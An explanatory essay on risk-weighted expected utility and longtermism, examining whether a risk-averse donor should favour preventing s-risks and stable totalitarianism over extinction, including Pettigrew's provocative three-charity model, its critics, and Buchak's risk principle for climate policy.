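# Risk aversion as a reason to prioritize preventing the worst futures over preventing extinction

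## The choice between preventing extinction and preventing the worst futures

A foundation with a fixed sum to spend on humanity's distant future can try to lower the chance that humanity dies out, or the chance that it survives into a terrible future, with suffering on an enormous scale or a tyranny that nobody can end. One argument for putting more of the money into preventing terrible futures is that a cautious person, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, should worry most about outcomes worse than extinction.

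Spending to prevent extinction and spending to prevent the worst futures both make most sense under longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities. A longtermist might put a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely for centuries ahead of a programme that relieves poverty now. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend a strong version, on which the most important feature of an action is, in many situations, its effect on the long-run future. They argue that even conservative estimates of the future population are enormous, and that harm to a person matters equally whenever it happens. The main doubt is practical, because later decisions can undo most of what people do today and nobody gets reliable feedback on attempts to shape the next millennium, as Baumann (2020) points out in *Arguments for and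 against a focus on s-risks*. The dispute also affects budgets. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about speculative future threats make spending on poverty, global health and climate change look relatively better.

Longtermists distinguish the two kinds of work. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) treat the risk of premature extinction separately from attempts to influence which lasting state humanity settles into if it survives. Work to prevent extinction, such as deflecting an asteroid, lowers the probability that humanity dies out, however good or bad the future that follows would be. Work to prevent the worst futures takes survival as given and lowers the probability or severity of long futures that contain far more bad than good.

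Discussion of the worst futures focuses mainly on astronomical suffering and stable totalitarianism. Astronomical suffering is severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth, and a risk of it is called an s-risk. For example, an advanced AI system might run vast numbers of simulated minds for its own purposes, regardless of their pain. Stable totalitarianism is a regime of total control that people can no longer overthrow, reform or outlive, such as a world government whose surveillance detects every plot against it before anyone can act.

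An s-risk does not have to make the whole future worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. The event would cause more suffering than anything in history, but someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would still consider that future overwhelmingly good. The argument from caution depends on the possibility of futures that are bad on balance.

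### Expected utility and risk aversion

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew questions this rule in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024). He imagines a donor, Sheila, who cares only about the total happiness in the world. One option adds exactly 49 happy people to the future. The other has an even chance of adding 100 or none. If each happy life counts for one unit, the safe option is worth 49 and the gamble 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the gamble has the higher expected utility. Pettigrew thinks Sheila can rationally refuse it.

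If she does, she is risk-averse: she gives worse outcomes more weight in the choice than their probability alone would give them. The phrase has other senses. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on fitting AI agents to people's attitudes to risk, separates several and describes this one as caring more about avoiding the worst cases than about gaining the best. (A donor who minds the chance that her own gift achieves nothing, whatever happens to the world, has a different attitude again.)

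The best-developed theory of Sheila's attitude is risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. It keeps the probabilities and utilities of the standard theory and adds a risk function, r, that turns probabilities into weights. The function runs continuously upward from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. In the version that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give, with the outcomes called o:

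REU = sum over all outcomes o of [ r(P(o or better)) − r(P(better than o)) ] × u(o)

Here u(o) is the utility of outcome o and P is probability. An outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank. If r(x) = x, the bracket equals the probability of o, and the rule reduces to expected utility. A convenient family of risk functions is r(x) = x^k. If k = 1, the agent is risk-neutral, and if k is above 1, some of the weight moves from better outcomes to worse ones.

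If r(x) = x², the bad outcome in Sheila's gamble has weight r(1) − r(0.5) = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the good outcome has weight r(0.5) = 0.25. The gamble's REU is therefore 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, while the safe option's stays at 49 because its outcome is certain. Sheila would prefer any guaranteed number of lives above 25 to the gamble. Much milder caution would also make her refuse it, since she prefers the 49 lives whenever r(0.5) is below 0.49. For r(x) = x^k, that means an exponent above roughly 1.03. Pettigrew (2022), in a preprint of the same title, works out that threshold for an earlier version of the example, in which Sheila is a birdwatcher choosing between 49 certain new species and an even chance of 100.

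Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, writes the same quantity in a form that shows more clearly where the caution enters. The sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is sure of at least that much. For each step up the ranking, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far. With r(x) = x², the agent gives the worst outcome's utility full weight and gives each uncertain improvement less weight than its probability.

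One reason to take REU seriously is the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais published in 1953. In Mogensen's version, there are 100 lottery tickets. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on one. They then choose between $1 million on 11 tickets and $5 million on ten, with nothing on the rest. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities to the prizes lets both choices maximise expected utility, because the two choices differ only in the other 89 tickets, which pay $1 million under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second.

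REU allows this pattern. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, and again r(x) = x². The first gamble scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.99, just below the 1 of the certain million. In the second choice, the $5 million ticket scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and its rival scores 0.11² = 0.012. Defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain million includes regret, so it is a different outcome from simply winning nothing. Mogensen traces this reply to Howard Raiffa. People commonly choose this way, but that alone does not make the choice rational.

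Caution can also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve REU. A person may prefer $49 to an even chance of $100 because the second fifty dollars would do less for her than the first. Sheila's caution need not work this way. Pettigrew assumes that each happy life adds the same amount of good however many there already are, so 100 happy lives are more than twice as good as 49. Sheila can accept this and still decline to risk everything for the best outcome, because her caution is about how to pursue the good under uncertainty, not about what is good.

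### The argument in steps

It is easy to make the case for preventing the worst futures too short. A 2017 talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), presents a version that the speaker calls flawed: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks; s-risks are the worst risks; so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. That version leaves out how likely the risks are and what anyone can do about them. With risk aversion included, a fuller argument runs:

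1. Some possible long futures are worse than human extinction.
2. Work that makes human survival more likely also makes those futures more likely, along with the good ones.
3. A risk-averse agent gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probability, and these futures are the worst outcomes.
4. Some available work lowers the probability or severity of the worst futures without making extinction more likely.
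5. So a risk-averse agent should move effort from extinction-risk reduction to that work.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that only three outcomes are possible: a good long future worth 100 (50 per cent likely), extinction worth 0 (40 per cent), and a terrible long future worth −100 (10 per cent). A donor can afford one of two grants. A survival grant cuts the chance of extinction by 1.2 percentage points, with that probability going to the good and the terrible future in their existing ratio of five to one. The other grant moves 0.4 percentage points of probability from the terrible future to the good one.

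| | No grant | Survival grant | Grant against the terrible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good long future | 50% | 51% | 50.4% |
| Extinction | 40% | 38.8% | 40% |
| Terrible long future | 10% | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| Expected utility | 40 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| REU with r(x) = x² | 6 | 6.65 | 7.12 |

A donor who maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either grant. For the risk-averse donor, the grant against the terrible future does about 1.7 times as much good, because risk aversion raises the weight on that future from its probability of 0.10 to 0.19 and lowers the weight on the good future from 0.50 to 0.25.

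The sizes of the two grants' effects matter as much as the donor's attitude to risk. The risk-neutral donor switches to the grant against the terrible future only if it moves more than 0.4 points, while the risk-averse donor switches at about 0.23. Whether real projects meet even the lower threshold is an empirical question, and a donor who could do ten times as much to prevent extinction for the same money would still choose to prevent extinction.

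Hardly anyone denies the first premise in the abstract, since a billion years of universal torment would be worse than extinction. It is harder to judge whether particular futures would be. A cruel totalitarian regime could last forever and still leave most of its subjects with lives worth living, so it is unclear whether permanent totalitarianism, a future that people fear, would actually be worse than extinction.

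Pettigrew reports that many longtermists share the assumption behind the second premise, which is that cutting extinction risk raises the chances of happy and miserable long futures in proportion to their present chances. Pandemic prevention seems to fit this assumption, because a vaccine has no obvious effect on the character of the society it saves. Other projects fit it less well. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes in its 2016 paper that greater global stability plausibly makes both survival and a good outcome more likely, while disaster shelters might help humanity survive but leave the survivors to rebuild with worse values. If work on survival also tends to improve the future, the second premise weakens.

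The third premise combines arithmetic with a moral claim. An imagined choice among three charities applies the arithmetic to a fuller model, with four possible futures instead of three. The moral claim is that people ought to be cautious in this way when they act for others. Climate policy is a test case for this claim because nobody can yet ask the people who will bear the consequences about their attitudes to risk. The cautious donor is another test case, because the donor may be averse to something other than a bad future.

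Kowalczyk and Venkatesh come closest to the fourth premise. They suggest that someone whose overriding aim is to avoid a long miserable future might do better to work directly on threats such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty. The 2016 paper is even more optimistic. It suggests that avoiding whole classes of very bad outcomes could be easier than achieving the narrower goal of a future with great happiness and little suffering. This is a conjecture, and the paper gives no example of a project with a measured effect. Conflict between AI systems is a difficult case for it, because the danger comes from systems that do not yet exist.

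The conclusion also assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same money. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, may lower both the risk of extinction and the risk of the worst futures. To the extent that it does, a donor has little money to move from one kind of work to the other.

### How this differs from a special concern for suffering

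People who give priority to preventing the worst futures usually do so for reasons other than risk aversion. Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. As Baumann presents it, the usual case for working on s-risks combines longtermism, a suffering focus, and the claim that guarding against particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce expected suffering. He adds that a suffering focus need not be a moral view, because someone who counts happiness and suffering equally but expects the future to go badly may reach the same priority.

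The Center on Long-Term Risk expresses the trade-off as a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness that can make up for a given amount of suffering on a person's values. It compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, which are worth buying only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than the exchange rate.

In the three-outcome example the expected ratio is five to one. A donor who counts suffering six times as heavily as happiness will find that the survival grant does harm on balance: one extra percentage point of the good future adds 1, and 0.2 extra points of the terrible future subtract 1.2. This donor is neutral towards risk. She multiplies by plain probabilities and differs from the others only in how bad she thinks the terrible future is. The risk-averse donor puts the two long futures at an even 100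 and −100, as a classical utilitarian would, and the asymmetry comes from the decision rule. That is why the argument can reach people who reject suffering-focused ethics. (If her caution were much greater, with k above about 3.8, the survival grant would also lower the REU in this example. Pettigrew's title refers to conclusions of that kind.)

The two attitudes can even lead to opposite choices. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, ours and one nearby. There is a 30 per cent chance that all civilisations turn into dystopias, each worth −100, and a 70 per cent chance that they all turn into utopias, each worth 100. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(x) = x², that gamble is not worth taking on any planet, so humanity will end its own civilisation sooner or later. It can do so now, or wait to find out whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there too. There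 is an even chance that it can.

Acting now has an REU of −2, and waiting has an REU of −15.5. Waiting gives a 50 per cent chance of the middling result in which both planets are empty, and that takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Someone who maximises expected utility and counts dystopia as three times as bad as utopia is good also rejects the gamble on each planet. But for her acting now is worth −20 and waiting −10, so she waits, because waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the neighbouring planet. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether REU's odd verdict counts heavily against it.

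Risk aversion does not determine which outcome is worst. Some people hold that the existence of human beings has great value however badly they live, and if they believe this strongly enough, they will rank even a long, miserable future above extinction. The extra weight then falls on extinction, and risk aversion becomes a reason to spend more on survival. The same is true for a donor who doubts that any lasting future would be bad on balance. If the terrible future in the example is worth 10 instead of −100, extinction becomes the worst outcome. Its probability is still 0.40, but its weight under r(x) = x² is now 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

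## Three charities: ending humanity, saving it, or preventing a miserable future

The example with two grants used round numbers, but Pettigrew builds a model on the scale that longtermists have in mind, in which the possible futures are enormous and even a large donation changes their probabilities by tiny amounts. In this model, a moderately cautious donor concludes that preventing extinction makes humanity's prospects worse, which is a stronger conclusion than that she should move some of her money away from it.

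The donor has a large sum and three options. She can leave it unspent, which keeps the status quo, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which Pettigrew invented for the argument and which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The two charities change the chance of survival in opposite directions. If a slight increase in that chance makes the donor's prospect worse, a slight decrease makes it better, so comparing the charities is a way to test whether survival is worth paying for.

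Pettigrew distinguishes four futures and measures each in utiles, where one utile is a year of human life lived with extraordinary happiness.

- In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live at that level for a billion years. That makes 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^19 utiles.
- The middling future is a catch-all for many good-but-not-great histories, some long and mediocre, some shorter and happier. He values it at 10^11 utiles, equal to ten years of extraordinary happiness for ten billion people.
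- If extinction comes within the next century, people have lived at a mediocre level until then. He takes a hundred years at the average level of a billion-year middling future, which comes to 10^4 utiles.
- In the long miserable future, ten billion people at a time live for a billion years, most of them in unremitting pain, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. He assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the value is −10^19.

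He sets the probability of extinction this century at one in a hundred, which he calls conservative. He takes the long happy future to be a thousand times less likely than extinction, and the long miserable future to be a hundred times less likely than the happy one. The last ratio is a concession to longtermists, who expect the great gains in human well-being of the past thousand years to continue. The middling future has the remaining probability, about 99 per cent.

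Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 10^-5, in opposite directions. (The text of the 2022 preprint gives this as one in ten thousand, but the table and formulas use one in a hundred thousand.) The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion to their current values.

| Future | Utility | Probability now | Change from the Happy Future Fund | Change from the Quiet End Foundation |
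|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 | +1.0 × 10^-10 | −1.0 × 10^-10 |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 0.99 | +1.0 × 10^-5 | −1.0 × 10^-5 |
| Extinction | 10^4 | 10^-2 | −10^-5 | +10^-5 |
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 | +1.0 × 10^-12 | −1.0 × 10^-12 |

The Happy Future Fund shifts probability from extinction almost entirely to the middling future, but almost all of the gain in expected utility comes from the extra one-in-ten-billion chance of the long happy future. That chance adds about a billion utiles, while the middling future adds about one million and the extra chance of misery subtracts about ten million. Pettigrew compares the total with the benefit of a same-sized donation that would certainly save a hundred small children from a fatal illness, adding around 7,000 years of life. A donor who maximises expected utility gives to the Happy Future Fund and ranks the Quiet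 End Foundation last, because it lowers expected utility by about a billion utiles.

### Why caution reverses the order

Under risk-weighted expected utility with r(x) = x^1.5, the long happy future no longer dominates the sum. Because it is the best outcome, its weight is r(10^-5), or about 3.2 × 10^-8, which is roughly 1/300 of its probability. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight is 1 − r(1 − 10^-7), or about 1.5 × 10^-7, which is 1.5 times its probability. The miserable future therefore has nearly five times the weight of the long happy future, although it is a hundred times less likely.

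A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about 1.5 × 10^-12 to the weight on misery, a loss of 15 million utiles, and about 4.8 × 10^-13 to the weight on the happy future, a gain of 4.8 million. The middling future accounts for another 1.5 million of gain. On balance the donation does about 9 million utiles of harm, while a donation to the Quiet End Foundation does about 9 million of good.

Pettigrew states the result for exponents above 1.5, but with his inputs the ranking already reverses at about 1.41. Both exponents reflect ordinary caution. Someone with an exponent of 1.41 would take 38 certain happy lives over an even chance of 100, and someone at 1.5 would accept about 35 in place of that chance, or about 72 in place of an 80 per cent chance of 100. The ranking reverses because this caution is applied to a best case that is both enormously valuable and very unlikely.

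He concludes that a moderately risk-averse donor ought to prefer the Quiet End Foundation. He also concludes that everyone ought to prefer it, whatever their own attitude to risk, because people who choose on behalf of others should lean towards the more cautious attitudes among those affected. Climate policy is a test case for this principle.

Pettigrew does not want anyone to act on either conclusion. He offers the result as a challenge to longtermism and says he is not arguing for hastening extinction. He expects many readers to think it refutes the values or the consequentialism behind longtermism, but he is undecided himself.

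A reader could also blame the decision rule. Pettigrew himself once argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020) replies to that argument. In an online discussion of the preprint, one critic said that ordinary people would think it mad even to ask whether to end the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of a terrible future, when a wonderful one is far more likely. The critic concluded that if REU is meant to describe ordinary caution, it has failed.

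Pettigrew replied that expected utility recommends equally strange choices about the distant future. In his own model, it ranks the Happy Future Fund's one-in-ten-billion extra chance of utopia above saving ten million children for certain. But the objection still weakens REU more, because much of the support for REU comes from people's reactions to cases like the Allais paradox. The model's most extreme conclusion is therefore weak evidence for anything practical, though this doesn't show which rule is right.

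### Changing the values and the probabilities

Pettigrew tests whether the reversal depends on his inputs, beginning with the values. If counting animals and digital minds multiplies every utility by the same factor, the ranking of the charities stays the same. If these additional minds exist only in futures where humanity survives, the Quiet End Foundation's lead widens. He adds that human well-being has risen over the past few centuries, but livestock have grown in number while their average well-being has plummeted, so it is less safe to assume that the trend for all sentient beings is upward.

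The donor might instead value art, science and philosophy for their own sake. A happy future would contain a great deal of them and a miserable one would only lack them, so counting them improves the best case without making the worst case correspondingly worse. With an exponent of 1.5, Pettigrew finds that the foundation stays ahead unless these goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5. With a slightly more cautious exponent of 1.6, it stays ahead even if they multiply that value by eight. Recomputing from his inputs gives limits nearer 2.9 and 9.

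He also considers people who want humanity to continue, or who think that the living owe this to earlier generations who worked and made sacrifices for it. He answers that nobody wants humanity to continue regardless of how people live. Earlier generations hoped to hand on a good future, and a miserable one would betray that hope. For the same reason, he rejects the idea that the mere existence of intelligent beings makes a future better. On his view, they matter because they can do things like make art and care for one another, which they never do in the miserable future. Someone who values human existence as such will not be persuaded, and the arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement.

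The result also holds when he sets the probability of extinction at one in six, as the philosopher Toby Ord estimates, or at one in fifty, as users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated in August 2022. For every exponent of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead at any probability of extinction. It also stays ahead when the donation changes that probability by as little as 10^-7 or as much as 10^-2.

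The ranking becomes fragile in only one of Pettigrew's tests. Longtermists say they try to improve humanity's future as well as keep humanity alive, so he lets part of the donation make the better futures more likely, given survival. A parameter n sets the size of this effect. In his formula, the probability of the happy future roughly doubles and that of the miserable future falls to about one nth of what it was. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon overtakes the foundation as n rises. At 1.7 this takes an n of nearly 5, and at 2 the foundation is still ahead when n is 9.

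In this test, however, Pettigrew gives both charities the same improvement, arguing that if the Happy Future Fund can spend part of its money on better futures, so can the Quiet End Foundation. The comparison still depends on the small shift in extinction risk, because the far larger benefit is the same for both and cancels out. With an exponent of 1.7 and n = 2, the shared improvement is worth tens of thousands of times more than the difference between the charities. A donor who could fund that improvement would hardly care which charity provided it, and would want to know whether they could fund it separately.

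### The option that Pettigrew left out

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that Pettigrew gives the donor no option to work directly on preventing the miserable future. They arrange the four futures in a table, with the survival futures on the left, from happy at the top to miserable at the bottom, and extinction on the right. Pettigrew compares moving probability to the right, towards extinction, with moving it to the left. A donor who dreads the miserable future can also move probability upwards, from that future to a better one.

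The argument holds whether the donor is risk-seeking, risk-neutral or extremely cautious. Moving some probability from the miserable future to extinction gives her a better chance of an outcome at least as good as extinction. Moving the same amount to the middling future raises that chance equally, and also raises her chance of an outcome at least as good as the middling one. The risk function always rises with probability, so this extra chance makes the second shift better.

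In Pettigrew's numbers this advantage is tiny. For any donor, however cautious, avoiding the miserable future gains about 10^19 utiles, and ending up in the middling future instead of extinction adds at most 10^11, one part in a hundred million. So the choice depends on how much each kind of work reduces the probability of misery for the same money. The Quiet End Foundation reduces the probability of every survival future, including the miserable one, by only about one part in 100,000. A direct project that cuts the probability of misery by the same proportion, and leaves the probabilities of extinction and the happy future unchanged, is better whatever the donor's attitude to risk. The argument for the foundation therefore works only if no project of the same cost can reduce the risk of misery by even one part in 100,000.

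Kowalczyk and Venkatesh anticipate the reply that threats such as tyranny and war can return after people have defeated them, whereas extinction is permanent. This does lower the value of direct work. If there is a 90 per cent chance that later generations undo a reform, the reform has to achieve ten times as much to start with. But that only raises the bar from one part in 100,000 to one part in 10,000, which is still low.

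Their other objection is that working towards extinction could itself make the miserable future more likely. They doubt that anyone could bring about the peaceful ending that Pettigrew imagines, and they expect real attempts to harm people now and leave a worse world for the survivors. Even a very small effect of this kind would defeat the argument. The foundation adds 10^-5 to the probability of extinction and removes only 10^-12 from that of the miserable future. If its work also raised the probability of the miserable future by one ten-millionth as much as it raised that of extinction, it would no longer reduce the risk of misery, and it would be worse than doing nothing for every donor, however cautious. Pettigrew avoids this only by stipulating that the foundation's work can have no effect other than causing extinction.

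Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also think direct work is more feasible than Pettigrew's alternative and depends less on the theory being right, since reducing war and poverty would help people alive today too.

### How much direct work would have to achieve

Their reply shows that a better option could exist, but not how good it would have to be to beat the Happy Future Fund. We can calculate this from Pettigrew's numbers by adding a third charity, called here the Misery Prevention Fund, that moves a share of the miserable future's probability to the middling future and changes nothing else. The calculations below do not appear in his paper or in Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's.

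Under expected utility, eliminating the probability of the miserable future would be worth about 10^12 utiles (its probability of 10^-7 times the 10^19 utiles at stake). The Happy Future Fund is worth about 10^9 utiles. The Misery Prevention Fund therefore has to eliminate one thousandth of the miserable future's probability to match the Happy Future Fund.

With risk aversion the calculation has the same form. Both charities change the probabilities so little that their effects on REU are very nearly proportional to the changes. Write s for the probability of the miserable future and p for that of the happy one. The share that the Misery Prevention Fund must remove is then approximately

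share = 1.01 × 10^-5 × [10^19 × p^k + 10^11 × 0.99^k − 10^19 × s] / (10^19 × s)

The number in front is the proportion by which the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of each survival future. The square bracket contains the gains from making happy and middling futures likelier and the loss from making a miserable one likelier. With an exponent of 1.2, the share falls to about 9 × 10^-5, because p^k is ten times smaller. The bracket reaches zero at an exponent of about 1.41. Above that, the Happy Future Fund does harm by the donor's standard, and any cut at all in the risk of misery beats it. The relevant comparison is then with the Quiet End Foundation, but beating it never takes a cut of more than about one part in 100,000.

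The Happy Future Fund lowers the 10^-2 probability of extinction by 10^-5, which is also a cut of one thousandth. So in this model, the risk-neutral donor should choose the Misery Prevention Fund if the same money buys a larger proportional cut in the risk of misery than in the risk of extinction. The donor with an exponent of 1.2 will choose it even if the risk of misery is ten times harder to reduce. She is only slightly cautious by Pettigrew's standard, since she would accept about 44 certain lives in place of an even chance of 100.

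The more cautious a donor is, the less it matters which future replaces the miserable one. To a risk-neutral donor, moving probability from the miserable future to the happy one is worth twice as much as moving it to the middling one. At an exponent of 1.2 it is worth only about 10 per cent more, and at 1.5 about 0.3 per cent more. A cautious donor can therefore concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes without planning for utopia, which is a much easier task for a charity.

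All this assumes that the Misery Prevention Fund leaves the probability of extinction unchanged, but some real work, notably on AI, probably changes several of these probabilities at once. No one has measured a project's effect on a risk of one in ten million. A donor can use the figures to see how effective a project would have to be, but still needs a reason to think that some project is that effective.

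### If the miserable future is less likely

The least secure number in the model is the 10^-7 probability of the miserable future. Pettigrew sets it at a hundredth of the happy future's probability because longtermists tend to be optimistic, rather than deriving it from evidence about how such a future might come about. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund again raises REU if the donor puts this probability below about 4 × 10^-8. With an exponent of 2, the threshold is about 10^-8.

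The critic in the online discussion found even a one in ten million chance of a miserable future hard to believe. The critic argued that keeping nearly everyone in misery with no way out would take total control, and that rulers with that much control could just as well keep their subjects blissful. Pettigrew answered that people often go on with lives that are no longer worth living, out of hope or attachment to others, so a miserable society would not need such complete control. Asked whether the result would hold if the probability were a thousand to a million times lower, he accepted that it was reasonably sensitive to the probability. But he said that the more risk-averse a donor is, the lower the probability of misery at which they would still prefer extinction.

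The reversal holds only within a narrow range of probabilities. At a probability of 10^-8, the miserable future subtracts about 10^11 utiles, as much as the middling future adds. Raising the exponent from 2 to 10 reduces the lowest probability at which the reversal holds only from about 9.9 × 10^-9 to about 9.0 × 10^-9, because the middling future is 99 per cent likely and risk aversion takes little weight from a nearly certain outcome. For the reversal to hold at a probability a thousand times lower than Pettigrew's, the exponent would have to be about 460. A donor that cautious would think a 99 per cent chance of saving 100 lives no better than saving one life for certain.

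So the result also depends on the value of the middling future, which Pettigrew's tests never change on its own. If that future were worth about seven times as much, the Happy Future Fund would come out ahead again at an exponent of 1.5. At an exponent of 2, ten times as much would be about enough, which means valuing the middling future at a century of very happy life for ten billion people instead of a decade. A decade looks low for the versions of this future that last a billion years, because it makes an average year of life in them worth about a third of a second of life in the happy future. That could be right if good and bad lives almost cancel out, and Pettigrew does say that many people in such a future would be miserable. But a slightly better mix would make it worth many times more, and no one can predict the mix that finely.

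A donor may also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Theories of choice for such cases give the same answer if every probability in the range favours the same option. But at moderate levels of caution, different probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7 favour different options, so the theories no longer give the same answer.

The case for the Misery Prevention Fund doesn't collapse in the same way. It does get weaker, because there is less risk to remove. Using the same formula, the cut it needs to match the Happy Future Fund is:

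| Exponent k | Miserable future at 10^-7 | Miserable future at 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 0.009% | 1% |
| 1.4 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | any cut | 0.04% |
| 2 | any cut | 0.009% |

In the right-hand column the Happy Future Fund is always worth funding, and no donor in the table would choose the Quiet End Foundation. Risk aversion still matters a great deal, since moving from an exponent of 1 to 1.5 makes the required cut about 250 times smaller. A donor who thinks the miserable future much less likely than Pettigrew does can therefore reject his reversal entirely and still, if she is risk-averse, have a strong reason to favour direct work. But she cannot support that work by arguing that the miserable future is probable, so she needs a project that can remove a noticeable fraction of a very small risk.

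### When a cautious donor will not wait

Direct work on the worst futures takes time, and one common reason for wanting humanity to last is that it would give people time to learn how good the future is likely to be and to gain the power to prevent disasters. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede to Pettigrew that REU undermines this reason. Decision theorists already knew that a risk-averse person who follows REU may turn down free information. Buchak defends such refusals by arguing that information can mislead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh designed their two-planet example, "Doom Twice or Once", to show that such a person may also turn down a new ability, even though an ability cannot mislead them.

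In that example, ending civilisation on our planet at once had an REU of −2, while waiting for an even chance of reaching the neighbouring planet had an REU of −15.5. Waiting roughly halves the weight on the neighbour's dystopia, from 0.51 to about 0.28, but cuts the weight on the neighbour's utopia to a quarter, from 0.49 to about 0.12.

Their footnote gives an REU of −4 for leaving both civilisations to their fate and 0 for emptying both planets for certain. So waiting, and then doing on each planet whatever the donor herself thinks best, is worse than never intervening.

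Someone moved by suffering would wait until other planets could be helped too. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh connect that attitude with a remark by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who suggested that people who truly took on all the suffering in the world would annihilate this planet and any others like it. A proponent of extinction who is moved by risk aversion may have no wish to reach other planets. Both donors might give to the Misery Prevention Fund today. But if a charity offered to develop the means of helping a second planet, the donor concerned with suffering would pay for it, while the risk-averse donor would give up as much as 13.5 units of value, more than an eighth of the value of utopia on one planet, to avoid having to wait for it.

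## Climate policy and the risk attitudes of future people

So far, the donor has chosen cautiously because she is averse to risk herself. Pettigrew makes the stronger claim that everyone should choose cautiously for humanity, whatever their own attitude to risk. This claim builds on Buchak's *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), which argues that climate policy should be very cautious because nobody knows which risks future people would accept.

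### Choosing for someone else

Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable in a person's own affairs. People want to avoid very bad outcomes and also want a chance of very good ones, and no argument settles how to trade one aim against the other. In her example, someone could reasonably choose either music school, which offers a one in ten chance of a career worth 10, or law school, which offers a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1. But choosing law would be too cautious if the chance of succeeding in music were 98 per cent, and choosing music would be reckless if that chance were one in a thousand.

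Buchak's Risk Principle applies to a choice we make for one other person. If we know his attitude to risk, we should use it. If we don't, we should choose as though he had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Even the most cautious reasonable person would accept the risks we then take, so the person we chose for cannot reasonably complain that we took too many.

She illustrates this with a carpool driver who discovers that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to take them in that car, but not to arrive late because she was repairing the belts, even if it turns out that they would all rather have ridden without them. Tastes are different, in that someone buying ice cream for a friend can pick chocolate on very slight evidence that the friend prefers it, because no flavour is the default.

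### From one person to future generations

To apply the principle to climate policy, Buchak assumes that policymakers answer to everyone in their charge, including people who will live in the next 200 years or so, and that the interests of future people count as much, or nearly as much, as ours. She then compares an "industrious" policy, which allows any level of emissions, with a "precautionary" one, which limits them. Her numbers are illustrative, and the disaster she considers is six degrees of warming.

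| | Present people | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Industrious policy | 5% chance of −1,000, 95% chance of 500 | 5% chance of −10,000, 95% chance of 500 |
| Precautionary policy | 1% chance of −1,000, 99% chance of 0 | 1% chance of −10,000, 99% chance of 0 |

Future people who maximise expected utility would choose the industrious policy, which has an expected utility of −25, over the precautionary one, which has −100. If their risk function is r(p) = p^2.5, they prefer the precautionary policy, which has a risk-weighted value of about −248, compared with −764 for the industrious one. Much milder risk aversion would also be enough, since their preference switches at an exponent of about 1.18. Present people lose only a tenth as much in the disaster, and they prefer the industrious policy until their exponent is nearly 10.

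So the two groups disagree, and Buchak does not commit to one rule for settling the disagreement. She considers a rule that forbids any risk that a single member of the group would refuse, but allows that it may be too cautious. She relies on the weaker claim that future people are at least as numerous as present people and have more at stake, so their preferences must count at least as heavily. In her example, this is just enough to favor the precautionary policy. If we add up the risk-weighted values, with groups of equal size and risk-neutral present people, the precautionary policy comes out ahead only if future people's exponent is above about 2.3. If future people are twice as numerous, an exponent above about 1.7 is enough.

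The argument applies even to people who are not cautious themselves. An official who would take the gamble for herself must still limit emissions, because a reasonable future person might refuse it. She also cannot assume that future people are as willing to take risks as she is. Buchak says that a small group may decide for a larger one if the larger group has agreed to this or if the small group resembles it in the relevant ways. Future people have not agreed, and we have no good reason to think that their attitudes to risk are like ours.

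Attitudes to risk matter so much for climate policy and the long-term future because nobody can repeat either gamble. Two people may reasonably choose differently between a certain $4 and a single coin flip for $10 or nothing. But almost everyone would choose a long series of such flips over a certain $4 for each one, because the series is nearly certain to average about $5 a flip.

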